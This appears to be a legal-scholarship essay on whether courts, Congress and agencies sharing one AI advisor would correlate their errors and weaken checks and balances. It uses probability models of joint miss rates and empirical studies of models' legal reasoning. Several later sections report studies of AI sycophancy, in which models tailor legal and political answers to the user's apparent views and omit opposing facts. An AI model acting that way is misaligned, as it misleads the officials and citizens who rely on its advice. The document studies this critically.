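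The parties in *La Buy* could object to the referral because the judge had issued an order. The Michigan Law Review note *Federal Procedure* recounts that all of them asked him to withdraw it. Objecting matters because an improper referral does not deprive a court of its power to hear the case, and the Tenth Circuit's *Polin v. Dun & Bradstreet Inc* treats it as an abuse of discretion at most. A party who never learns that the judge's clerk relied on an AI system cannot object, and the judiciary's interim guidance only asks judges to consider disclosing such use.

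Constitutional doctrine on relations between the branches is mainly about power. According to Elizabeth Magill's *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), courts try to keep legislative, executive and judicial power in different branches and to preserve a balance among the three. Magill criticizes both commitments. Courts call it aggrandizement when one branch takes power that belongs to another, and encroachment when it interferes with another's work. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of the Government Accountability Office dictate spending cuts to the President. Because Congress could remove that official, the Court reasoned that Congress had kept control over the law's execution, even though it had never removed anyone from the office.

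Two branches that each choose to buy Claude have taken nothing from each other, so neither concept fits. Both concepts would fit much better if the White House could rewrite the system prompt for the judges' assistant or switch the assistant off during a lawsuit. *Bowsher* suggests that a court might object to such a power even if no President had used it.

Limits on handing government power to private parties seem unlikely to restrict the use of AI advisors, even though private companies make the models. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Later decisions allow private bodies to help an agency as long as the agency stays in charge. The Court applied that rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to a private company that estimates how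 much money a telephone subsidy fund needs. The challengers objected that the Federal Communications Commission nearly always accepted the company's figures, but the Court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the final say. An AI company whose model advises officials has even less formal authority, since the model's answers bind nobody. By the Court's reasoning, even an official who accepts every answer has not delegated power to the company.

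Whether the President must exercise independent judgment is less clear, and *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) raises it as an open question. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, notes that the President cannot delegate some acts, including the decision whether to approve a bill. A President who signed whatever an AI recommended would still be the one signing. But if congressional staff had drafted the bill with the same AI, the veto would provide little of the second look at bad laws that Hamilton wanted from it. Members of Congress have no comparable duty and may vote for almost any reason.

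These rules, with the partial exception of *Loper Bright*, depend on who controls a decision. Almost none of them cover a case where a model leads an agency and a court into the same mistake without anyone intending it.

### Law schools, databases and the government's own lawyer

There is good reason to think this gap in the law is harmless. Lawyers in all the branches have long attended the same law schools, read the same newspapers and used the same legal databases, whose editors summarize and classify court opinions. The Supreme Court also regularly gets legal advice from the executive branch, which it is supposed to check. The Solicitor General, who argues the executive's cases there, files briefs at the Court's request in disputes where the government is not a party. Checks and balances have survived these shared influences, so they should also survive a shared AI advisor.

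The courts also have long experience with errors in shared sources. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), a party relied on a summary, printed above an earlier Supreme Court opinion, that misstated what the Court had decided. The justices replied that such summaries are not the Court's work and went by the opinion itself. Supreme Court opinions still come with a warning that cites the case. Readers could catch the mistake because the original was in the same volume, and a clerk can catch this kind of mistake by an AI system by opening the cases it cites.

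Three features of an AI advisor weaken the comparison with shared sources such as treatises and law schools. It answers the particular question, whereas a treatise explains how courts read statutes and leaves the reader to apply that to the case at hand. It can also write the memo or the opinion, so officials may miss flaws in the argument that they would have noticed while writing it. And its developer can change it for every user at once. Law schools also influence how officials think, but they have thousands of professors who disagree with one another.

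None of these features is new on its own. The Solicitor General's brief answers the particular question, clerks and lobbyists have always drafted text for officials, and a database company could change its rankings overnight and affect every branch. But the combination is new, and so is the privacy. Everyone knows whose side the Solicitor General is on, and in an ordinary case the opposing lawyers file a reply. In the review of Yowell's book, Vermeule described court procedure as a way of giving no party an advantage in presenting information to the judge. A chatbot's answer to a clerk reaches the judge without either party seeing it. Newspaper errors are public, so a reader who knows better can write in, but two officials who get the same wrong answer in separate chats have no way of noticing that they did.

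The reply shows that an AI advisor can create a kind of overlap that older sources did not, but not that the overlap is large. Courts work much as before when a clerk uses AI to find cases and then reads them, but a good deal changes when the clerk edits an AI's finished analysis, especially if the agency's lawyer did the same. The extra risk also depends on how often the model gives the clerk and the lawyer the same wrong answer, which can't be determined by reasoning about institutions.

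### The stronger President

Recent legal writing on AI and the separation of powers has focused mainly on other questions. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House.

Rozenshtein's first mechanism is emergency power. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could create a lasting sense of crisis, and courts tend to defer to Presidents in a crisis. The second is perfect enforcement. Agencies have never had the staff to pursue every violation, so officials have had to choose which ones to pursue, and Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that they would. A system that detected every visa overstay would remove the need to choose and make the same laws far more severe. Third, the government could flood the public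 with messages tailored to each person, because the First Amendment does not limit how much the government may say. The fourth mechanism is secrecy in national security. Classified programs would use AI that even its designers cannot fully explain, and operations could finish before Congress heard of them.

The fifth gives the lecture its title. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the President is entitled to control everything the executive branch does, but in practice no one can supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a President's speeches, orders and posts, which officials would have to consult before acting. They could then get the President's "opinion" on matters the President had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels. This would remove friction, including dissent by experts and delay by civil servants, that Rozenshtein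 suggests may help protect people from tyranny.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on that last mechanism. He doubted that a system could learn preferences as unstable as President Trump's well enough to decide, for example, whether to strike a suspected drug boat a second time. He also asked what would happen to the new facts that emerge when departments argue with one another. Rozenshtein fell back on a smaller claim, that even a President who is 10 percent more powerful would be a very big deal. Goldsmith thought this claim was much easier to defend.

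DiNapoli thinks the larger danger is information flowing up to one model that advises the President. He suggests building that model from several agents with separate data, so that a fact invented by one would not reach the others. This is close to a concern about common error, but all the agents would serve the same office.

Rozenshtein's five mechanisms do not include a common advisor across the branches. He argues that Congress and the courts fail because they are too slow, lack information or prefer to defer. He wants Congress to rebuild its technical staff and judges to have access to AI experts, but warns that both might understand the technology and defer anyway. The failures he describes are mostly of information and interest, and they call for giving Congress and the courts more capable tools. The quickest way to do that is to buy the commercial models that agencies already use.

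That remedy would increase the overlap, and a committee that shares the agency's advisor may miss what the agency missed. The remedy may still be worthwhile in the situation Rozenshtein describes, because without any comparable tool the committee may never get through the agency's documents.

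## How much does a check lose when two branches share the same errors?

Probability theory offers a way to weigh the accuracy a shared advisor adds against the overlap it creates in the branches' mistakes. Condorcet, writing about juries, and Landau, writing about government agencies, worked out the basic ideas long before officials had AI.

### Juries and airliners

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked when a group judges better than its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his answer for a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. For example, if each voter is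 right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters and 94.2% with five.

A court can set aside the home-office rule even if the agency and Congress both think it is lawful, so the branches don't settle the question by majority vote. The political scientist Martin Landau described an arrangement closer to this in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He began with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot made up for a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought administrators were wrong to treat all duplication in government as waste.

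Landau's argument depends on multiplying error rates. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that enough unreliable parts can make a system as reliable as anyone wants. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau concluded from this that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring geometric increases in reliability. If one check misses an unlawful rule 20% of the time, two independent checks both miss it 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time.

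Landau also valued duplication because it exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organization with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". If a committee and a court read the word "workplaces" differently, their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

This arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, pointed out in a passage quoted by Farnam Street that parts designed to be independent are "not necessarily" so. An extra component can even introduce a fault that makes them all fail together.

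### When errors go together

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another's votes, but a witness who lies convincingly may have fooled all of them.

A more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem includes both easy cases and misleading ones, which most people get wrong. Larger groups still do better overall, but their accuracy levels off below 100% because extra voters make the wrong verdict more likely in the misleading cases. By the same reasoning, a court can't protect itself against a misleading AI answer by hiring more clerks if they all start from that answer.

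Krishna Ladha (1992) extended Condorcet's model of majority voting to correlated votes. The majority in a very large group is still nearly certain to be correct if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. In later work, Ladha and others found conditions under which more independence makes the majority more accurate, because when one voter is wrong, another is then more likely to be right.

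The error correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. It gives a simple way to discount a number of opinions. Suppose n advisors each estimate what the home-office rule will cost, and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance, a measure of the typical size of the error, by n. If each pair of errors correlates at ρ, averaging divides the variance only by

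n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent opinions depends on ρ, the correlation between the advisors' errors. Three advisors count as about 2.1 if ρ is 0.2, but as only about 1.15 if ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.8, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25, so an official who consults a hundred advisors learns little more than one who consults a single advisor.

### The home-office rule in numbers

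The effective number describes averages, but a single catch may be enough to stop an unlawful rule. The relevant measure for a system of checks is therefore the joint miss rate, the probability that every check misses the same unlawful rule.

Suppose that the home-office rule is unlawful and that Congress and the court each miss this with probability q. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability q². If their errors are identical, both miss it whenever one does, which has probability q. The correlation fixes how far the joint miss rate lies between those two values:

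joint miss rate = q² + ρ(q − q²) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

If each branch misses a flawed rule 20% of the time (q = 0.2), both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 7.2% of the time when ρ = 0.2. The joint miss rate rises to 16.8% at ρ = 0.8 and 20% at ρ = 1, where the second branch adds nothing. The formula assumes that a catch by either branch stops the rule, which overstates Congress's power because a committee cannot cancel a rule.

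Correlated errors also make disagreement, the warning that Landau valued, less common. With independent errors, Congress and the court would disagree on 32% of unlawful rules. At ρ = 0.8 they would disagree on only 6.4%, so fewer of these rules would get a second look.

Now suppose both branches switch to one shared advisor and always follow it. The advisor misses 10% of unlawful rules, half the 20% that each branch missed before. But both branches now miss the same rules, so the joint miss rate is also 10%, two and a half times the original 4%. To keep the joint rate at 4%, the advisor would have to miss no more than 4% of unlawful rules, a fifth of each branch's original rate.

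This comparison understates the case for the shared advisor because it assumes that the branches' errors were independent before. The common training of lawyers in Congress and the courts surely made some of those errors overlap. In this example, the two arrangements are equally good if the old correlation was 0.375, and the shared advisor is better if it was higher. At a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the old joint miss rate was 12%, which is worse than the rate with the shared advisor.

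The branches could also use two different advisors, each with a 10% error rate. If the advisors' errors were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1%, well below the original 4%. It would stay below 4% as long as the correlation between their errors was less than one third, so the advisors could be somewhat alike and still be worth having.

How much two advisors' errors can differ depends partly on what causes them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models trained on the same data and how often all of them get the same case wrong, which is the joint miss rate. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training again on the same data with fresh randomness can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data, and training on it again does little to fix them. The paper gives the example of a rare group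 of qualified applicants whom every model rejects because none of them appeared in the data. If the group makes up one applicant in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 37% chance of including none of them. It takes a sample of about 4,600 to bring that chance down to 1%.

Cohen and colleagues prove their results for programs that sort cases into two classes, not for chatbots. But if the public text that companies train their models on contains no correct account of the leading case on "workplaces", several models could misstate that case no matter how often their developers retrained them.

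### How often officials follow the advice

Officials don't adopt everything an AI system tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older model of correlated voting in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability. A shared advisor is like that leader, except that it doesn't vote.

Suppose each branch, independently of the other, adopts its advisor's answer in a share a of cases (the uptake) and judges the rest for itself. Let r be the correlation between the two advisors' errors, which is 1 if both branches get the same answers from the same system. Assume that advice and an official's own judgment are each wrong with probability q, and that officials' own errors are independent of each other and of the advisors' errors.

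Both branches adopt the advice in a² of cases, and in those cases they both miss the unlawful rule with probability q² + rq(1 − q). In all other cases at least one branch judges for itself, so the probability is only q². Weighting the two kinds of case gives

a²[q² + rq(1 − q)] + (1 − a²)q² = q² + a²rq(1 − q).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the joint miss rate, with ρ = a²r. If each branch follows the same advisor half the time, a = 0.5 and r = 1, so ρ = 0.25. With q = 0.2, the joint miss rate is then 8%, twice what it would be with no sharing but much less than 20%. These inputs are illustrative. Researchers can estimate r by comparing the wrong answers of different models, and a by observing what officials do with the advice.

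Because ρ depends on the product of the two branches' uptake rates, it stays low if either branch rarely follows the advisor. If the committee follows the advisor 80% of the time and the judge 10% of the time, a² becomes 0.8 × 0.1, so ρ is 0.08 and the joint miss rate is 5.3%. Federal judges' limited use of AI may therefore protect the check on agencies even if congressional staff use it heavily.

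A low average can also mislead, because nine tenths of the joint misses in the 50% example happen on rules that the advisor got wrong. When the advisor is right about an unlawful rule, each branch misses the problem 10% of the time, because it judges for itself half the time and is then wrong one time in five. That rate rises to 60% when the advisor is wrong. If the agency's own lawyers use the same advisor in the same way, all three branches miss an unlawful rule 4.4% of the time. This is more than five times the 0.8% that Landau's multiplication would give, whereas sharing doubled the joint miss rate of two branches.

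Assuming that the branches adopt advice independently probably understates the joint miss rate. Officials may rely on AI mainly when a question is long, technical or unfamiliar, and a statute that is hard for the committee's lawyer is likely to be hard for the clerk too. If both branches follow the advisor on the same half of the cases, the joint miss rate rises from 8% to 12%.

The assumption that advice is no better than officials' own judgment underrates a good advisor. Suppose the advisor is wrong 10% of the time, officials judging for themselves are wrong 20% of the time, and each branch follows the advisor half the time. Each branch's miss rate falls from 20% to 15%, but the chance that both miss rises slightly, from 4% to 4.5%. This is a small example of Vermeule's warning that improving the parts can make the whole worse. But an advisor wrong less than about 8.6% of the time would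 bring the chance of a joint miss below 4%.

These calculations assume that people's effort stays constant. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticizes earlier work on redundancy for making the same assumption, and its model lets agencies choose their own effort and policies. Vermeule described reviewers slackening because each counts on the next, which Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* calls free riding. If two independent branches each became careless enough to miss about 45% of unlawful rules, together they would do no better than one careful branch that missed 20%. An advisor that tempted officials to stop reading could weaken the check in this way even if its errors were unrelated to theirs.

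### Fewer lawful rules blocked

A check can also fail by stopping something lawful. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error, which at NASA meant launching an unsafe shuttle and grounding a safe one. *Redundancy* (Bednar 2012) makes a similar point about constitutional safeguards in federations. If safeguards react too rarely, members can exploit the federation, and if they punish too often, frustration with the whole system grows.

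A rule that has to get past everybody is easy to stop, whether it is good or bad. Acquisition Talk illustrates the general problem using a 100-step production process. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 36.6% of the time.

Suppose the home-office rule is lawful after all, and each branch wrongly objects to a lawful rule with probability f = 0.1. The chance that at least one of them objects is

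2f − f² − ρf(1 − f).

This is 19% if the two branches' errors are independent and 10% if they are identical, because both branches then wrongly object to the same rules. The table compares the two kinds of mistake, assuming the correlation is the same for both.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both branches miss an unlawful rule (q = 0.2) | The same, with q = 0.1 | At least one branch wrongly objects to a lawful rule (f = 0.1) |
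|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Whether shared errors do more harm than good depends on how many rules are unlawful and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 rules are unlawful. Moving from independent to identical errors lets 16 more unlawful rules survive but prevents 81 lawful ones from being blocked. Shared errors therefore do less harm overall unless letting an unlawful rule survive is more than about five times as harmful as blocking a lawful one. If half the rules were unlawful, 80 more would survive and only 45 more lawful ones would escape being blocked, so the case for shared errors would be much weaker.

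One reason to give more weight to the unlawful rules that everyone missed is that nobody knows to correct them, whereas an agency that loses in court can appeal or write a better rule. Still, someone who thinks American government already blocks too much could reasonably see correlated errors as a benefit.

### A better algorithm and worse hiring

The best-known result about many people relying on one algorithm comes from a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

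Suppose the algorithm correctly puts the best candidate first but mistakenly puts a weak one second. If both firms use it, whichever hires second gets the weak candidate. Independent recruiters would also make mistakes, but probably not the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people. Under many standard models of ranking, after the committee hires its first choice, it does better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire its original second choice.

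They prove that, under fairly natural conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. In the proof, the algorithm starts out no better than the recruiters and gradually improves. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with either the algorithm or its own recruiters. But a firm that uses recruiters does better when its rival uses them too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So at that point both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

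The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. An accurate enough algorithm makes everyone better off, and they stress that sharing does not always do harm. In one common model of ranking it makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the losses in a related kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

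That reassurance doesn't apply directly to government. In the hiring model, firms compete for candidates, and the second firm suffers because the first has already hired someone. A court, however, can still examine the home-office rule after a committee has done so. The hiring model also measures welfare as the sum of what each firm gets, so one good hire partly makes up for one bad one. With checks, a single catch can be enough, and the loss is greatest when both branches fail on the same rule. This is why a shared advisor with half the old error rate could raise the joint miss rate from 4% to 10%, while the hiring examples show losses of a few percent at most.

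Unlike the branches, the firms also have a reason to avoid sharing an algorithm. When the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters, one firm may keep its recruiters because it would otherwise risk being left with the algorithm's second choice. A committee's own work gets no worse when the court buys the same AI system. Their shared mistakes mostly harm the people who have to live under the rule, who have no say in which system either branch buys.

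## Does one AI system give a judge, a legislator and an agency the same advice?

The formula for the joint miss rate includes r, the correlation between the errors in two branches' advice. The examples set r to its upper limit of 1 whenever both branches used the same AI system. But a model's answer depends on the question, instructions and documents it receives, and an agency lawyer, a committee aide and a law clerk will seldom supply the same ones. Those differences hardly affect the answers to some legal questions but reverse the answers to others.

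### Cases that real judges had already decided

The best evidence that models give uniform advice comes from two studies in which Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran gave models cases that other researchers had given to federal judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) uses a dispute over a car accident. A driver has badly injured his passenger, and a court has put her pain, suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

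In a Wyoming case, a firm rule points to the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard that points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, though sympathy should not affect the result.

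By this measure, the 61 judges followed the law 52% of the time. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions of the case, and it followed the law every time. So did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Among older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 50%.

A shared advisor as good as GPT-5 would have improved review in this experiment. If two judges each err in 48% of cases for unrelated reasons, both err in about 23% of cases. Two judges who followed GPT-5 would have made no errors, so relying on the same advisor would have done no harm. GPT-4.1, however, was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, possibly because it favored the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the rule said. Two branches that relied on it would have made the same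 mistake in every Wyoming case, and asking it again would not have helped.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong as often as the 52% suggests. South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections to each state, so a judge who chose the law of the state where the accident happened may have been using discretion that the standard allows. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Many of them seem to have disliked the cap, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. Only 31% applied it, though the law called for it in 46% of their cases.

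Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) used an appeal from a war-crimes conviction. An earlier decision supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The 31 federal judges tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. The 91 law students, and GPT-4o in 100 runs, tended to follow the precedent and gave little weight to how sympathetic the defendant was. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges overturned it.

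Newer models have not moved closer to the judges. In 12 of 14 repetitions with other models or settings, the results were nearer to the students', although sympathy did affect some models' decisions. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Some irrelevant facts do affect models' decisions, however. In a small test reported in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), five models awarded employees roughly one and a half to three times as much for discrimination if their employer was a prestigious company.

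Posner and Saran think judges' differences in experience, ideology and moral commitment may be hard for AI to reproduce. For example, one judge might uphold the home-office rule because earlier cases treat any place of paid work as a workplace, while another might doubt that Congress meant to regulate kitchens. An employer who loses before the first judge has some chance of getting the second on appeal. If both judges relied on a model that reasons like the first, the appeal would be a much weaker check. Fewer judges would make mistakes if the first judge's reading were correct, but fewer would notice the error if it were wrong.

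### The same models with different instructions

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus two of the most contested questions in American law. One was whether every ban on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb is unconstitutional. The other was whether the Supreme Court should overrule its precedent allowing universities to consider race in admissions. They told each model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion with a clear yes or no.

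Both models followed the precedents of the time, which protected abortion and allowed affirmative action, when the prompt named no method of interpretation or described a liberal justice who lets the Constitution's meaning evolve. When the prompt described an originalist, who looks for what the text meant to the public when it was adopted, both models rejected both precedents. A longer description of originalism, which stressed that the original meaning is often unclear, reversed the abortion answer again. Two officials could therefore both ask for an originalist reading and get opposite answers on abortion, depending on how they described originalism.

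The two models agreed with each other on all eight prompts. Coan and Surden then gave them standard counterarguments, which they thought any first-year law student could formulate, and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed their answers all eight times. This was an illustration rather than a full experiment, and the companies have since replaced both models. But *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that arguments in a prompt shifted models' positions on political claims, and sometimes reversed them.

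By contrast, when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o which judicial philosophy to use in the war-crimes appeal, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction under all five they tried. Legal realists believe that judges do and should consider policy and morality as well as formal law, but when asked for a realist approach, GPT-4o merely gave policy reasons for the same result. The questions may explain the difference. The appeal came with a precedent on the exact point, whereas people have written at length about what originalism implies for abortion. Naming the method may therefore be enough to produce its usual answer on abortion. If that is right, a shared model will give the branches the most uniform advice where the law is fairly settled.

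Coan and Surden worry most that a confident answer hides the choices behind it. They asked both models whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes, bars the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house without permission. GPT-4 read "soldier" literally and answered that the amendment did not apply. Claude answered that it did, reading the word more broadly to include government officials, in line with the amendment's purpose. Neither answer was plainly wrong, but each depended on a choice between literal meaning and purpose that judges normally make themselves. Interpreting the word "workplaces" requires the same choice. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which using AI can move a value judgment into the prompt or the training but cannot remove it.

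### Three ways to ask about the home-office rule

Suppose the labor agency, the committee and the court have separate deployments of one model. The agency's system prompt instructs the model to support the agency's mission, and its document library contains the agency's past letters on the subject. An agency lawyer asks for a legal justification for "protecting remote workers". The committee's system prompt instructs the model to look for weaknesses, and an aide asks what gives the agency the power to "police private kitchens". The court's clerk uploads both sides' briefs and asks whether a home is a workplace under the statute. All three requests are reasonable, and each could lead the model toward a different answer.

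An AI system's advice depends partly on its system prompt. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to give five models a political persona. The persona changed where the models' answers fell between left and right, but it had almost no effect on how much a user's politics or opinions moved those answers. A committee that writes a skeptical system prompt may therefore still have an assistant whose answers shift toward the views of whichever aide is using it. System prompts can also rule out some answers, as when the House's Copilot refuses to criticize politicians.

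Documents can improve an answer, but a model may also rely on them too much. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models legal authorities that were sometimes misleading, and found that larger models were generally worse at resisting the misleading ones. A model with 120 billion weights did worse than one with 8 billion. If the agency's library contains an old letter that misstates the leading case on "workplaces", a more capable model might defend the mistake more fluently. Some models did better when asked to pick out the incorrect answer, which is closer to what a committee should ask them to do.

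The same model can support different sides of an issue depending on how a question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contested political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. The closed models varied widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in less than 1%. Building a political assumption into the question had an average effect of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the terms.

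A model may also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short biography of the user, every model they could analyze gave more liberal answers to liberals and more conservative ones to conservatives. The gap was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for one open-weight model. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on the same questions, varying only the asker's identity, and also found a large shift when the asker was a conservative Republican.

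There is evidence of sycophancy in legal work as well as in these tests of political opinions, although a question about a statute may leave less room to please the user. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how models advise clients, found that they can adopt the client's account as the premise of the analysis and then use real legal knowledge to support it. *DLawBench* calls the result "professionally packaged error". An agency lawyer who assumes that homes are workplaces could get a well-argued memo that leaves the assumption unchallenged.

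Chance also adds some variation. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked models which side should win a series of legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions when the wording was repeated exactly. Two officials with identical prompts might therefore get answers that differ only by chance.

### An advisor that agrees with everyone

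When the branches disagree, sycophancy makes the advice they receive less alike. An agency's lawyer gets a memo defending the agency's rule, while an aide to a hostile committee gets one attacking it. This lowers r and preserves the open disagreement that Landau valued as a sign of error.

An advisor that sides with its user also makes each branch less critical of itself. An agency's lawyers can fix an overreaching rule most easily, but a memo that confirms their plan may remove the doubt that would have led them to narrow it. A legislative committee, meanwhile, may object to more rules that are lawful. A judge would also learn less from those objections, because an advisor that finds fault with every rule its user dislikes gives little indication of which ones are unlawful.

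A sycophantic model gives the branches different advice only if they already disagree. If the committee's chair belongs to the President's party, the aide and the agency lawyer may both tell the model they want the rule to survive, and both may get reassuring advice. Sycophancy would then make their errors more alike at a time when, according to Levinson and Pildes, Congress is least inclined to object. Similarly, if a clerk mentions the judge's tentative view, the model could repeat it and add supporting citations.

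Users can reduce sycophancy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers moved with the user's framing, and found that they moved more when the user sounded more certain. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. A clerk could try a simple version of this by asking the question once from each side.

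If officials in all three branches did this, each would get a more candid answer, but the answers would also be more alike. Any mistake that came from the model rather than the user would then be more likely to reach all three branches.

### Shared conclusions and shared omissions

Two memos share a conclusion if they give the same answer, for example that a home is a workplace. They share an omission if neither mentions something a careful reader would need to know. Memos with opposite conclusions can still share an omission.

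Suppose a little-known section of the statute says that its safety standards do not apply inside private homes, and the model omits it. The agency's memo defends the rule with cases about the word "workplaces". The committee's memo attacks the rule over its cost and the invasion of privacy. The clerk gets a balanced summary of both arguments. None of the three officials learns about the section that would decide the case, though their advice seems independent because their memos disagree.

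Posner and Saran's war-crimes study gives a small example of an AI system leaving out the same consideration when the case changed. GPT-4o's decisions varied with the precedent, but none of its explanations in 100 runs made a policy argument, which the study defined as discussing how a ruling might affect future behavior. By comparison, 16% of the judges and 63% of the students made one. These were one-paragraph explanations written for an experiment, and GPT-4o would probably have made some policy arguments if the prompt had asked about policy, but an official would have to think of asking.

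Coan and Surden noticed that both models, when reasoning as originalists, found affirmative action unconstitutional, although there is a fairly strong scholarly consensus that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment permits it. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. A judge and a senator who each asked for an originalist reading could have received the same disputed answer, even from different companies' models, without learning that most scholars reject it.

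Other omissions depend on who is asking. In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, which covered 13 models, 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user. The share rose to 20% when the prompt gave the user's political identity, 28% when it gave the user's opinion, and 39% when it gave both. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies the same danger in legal summaries that a model writes for a particular role, such as defense attorney.

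The branches can correct this kind of omission by arguing with each other. If the agency's memo leaves out the facts against the rule and the committee's memo leaves out the facts for it, a hearing or a lawsuit can bring both sets together. But if both memos leave out the same section of the statute, it will come up only if someone finds it without the model's help.

Comparing only the conclusions of the agency's and the committee's memos would therefore underestimate how much the two branches' advice overlaps. A better test would be to give a model a rule with a known legal defect, ask about it as the lawyer, the aide and the clerk each would, and count how often all three answers omit the defect. None of these studies did that, so nobody yet knows how large r is for omissions.

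## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

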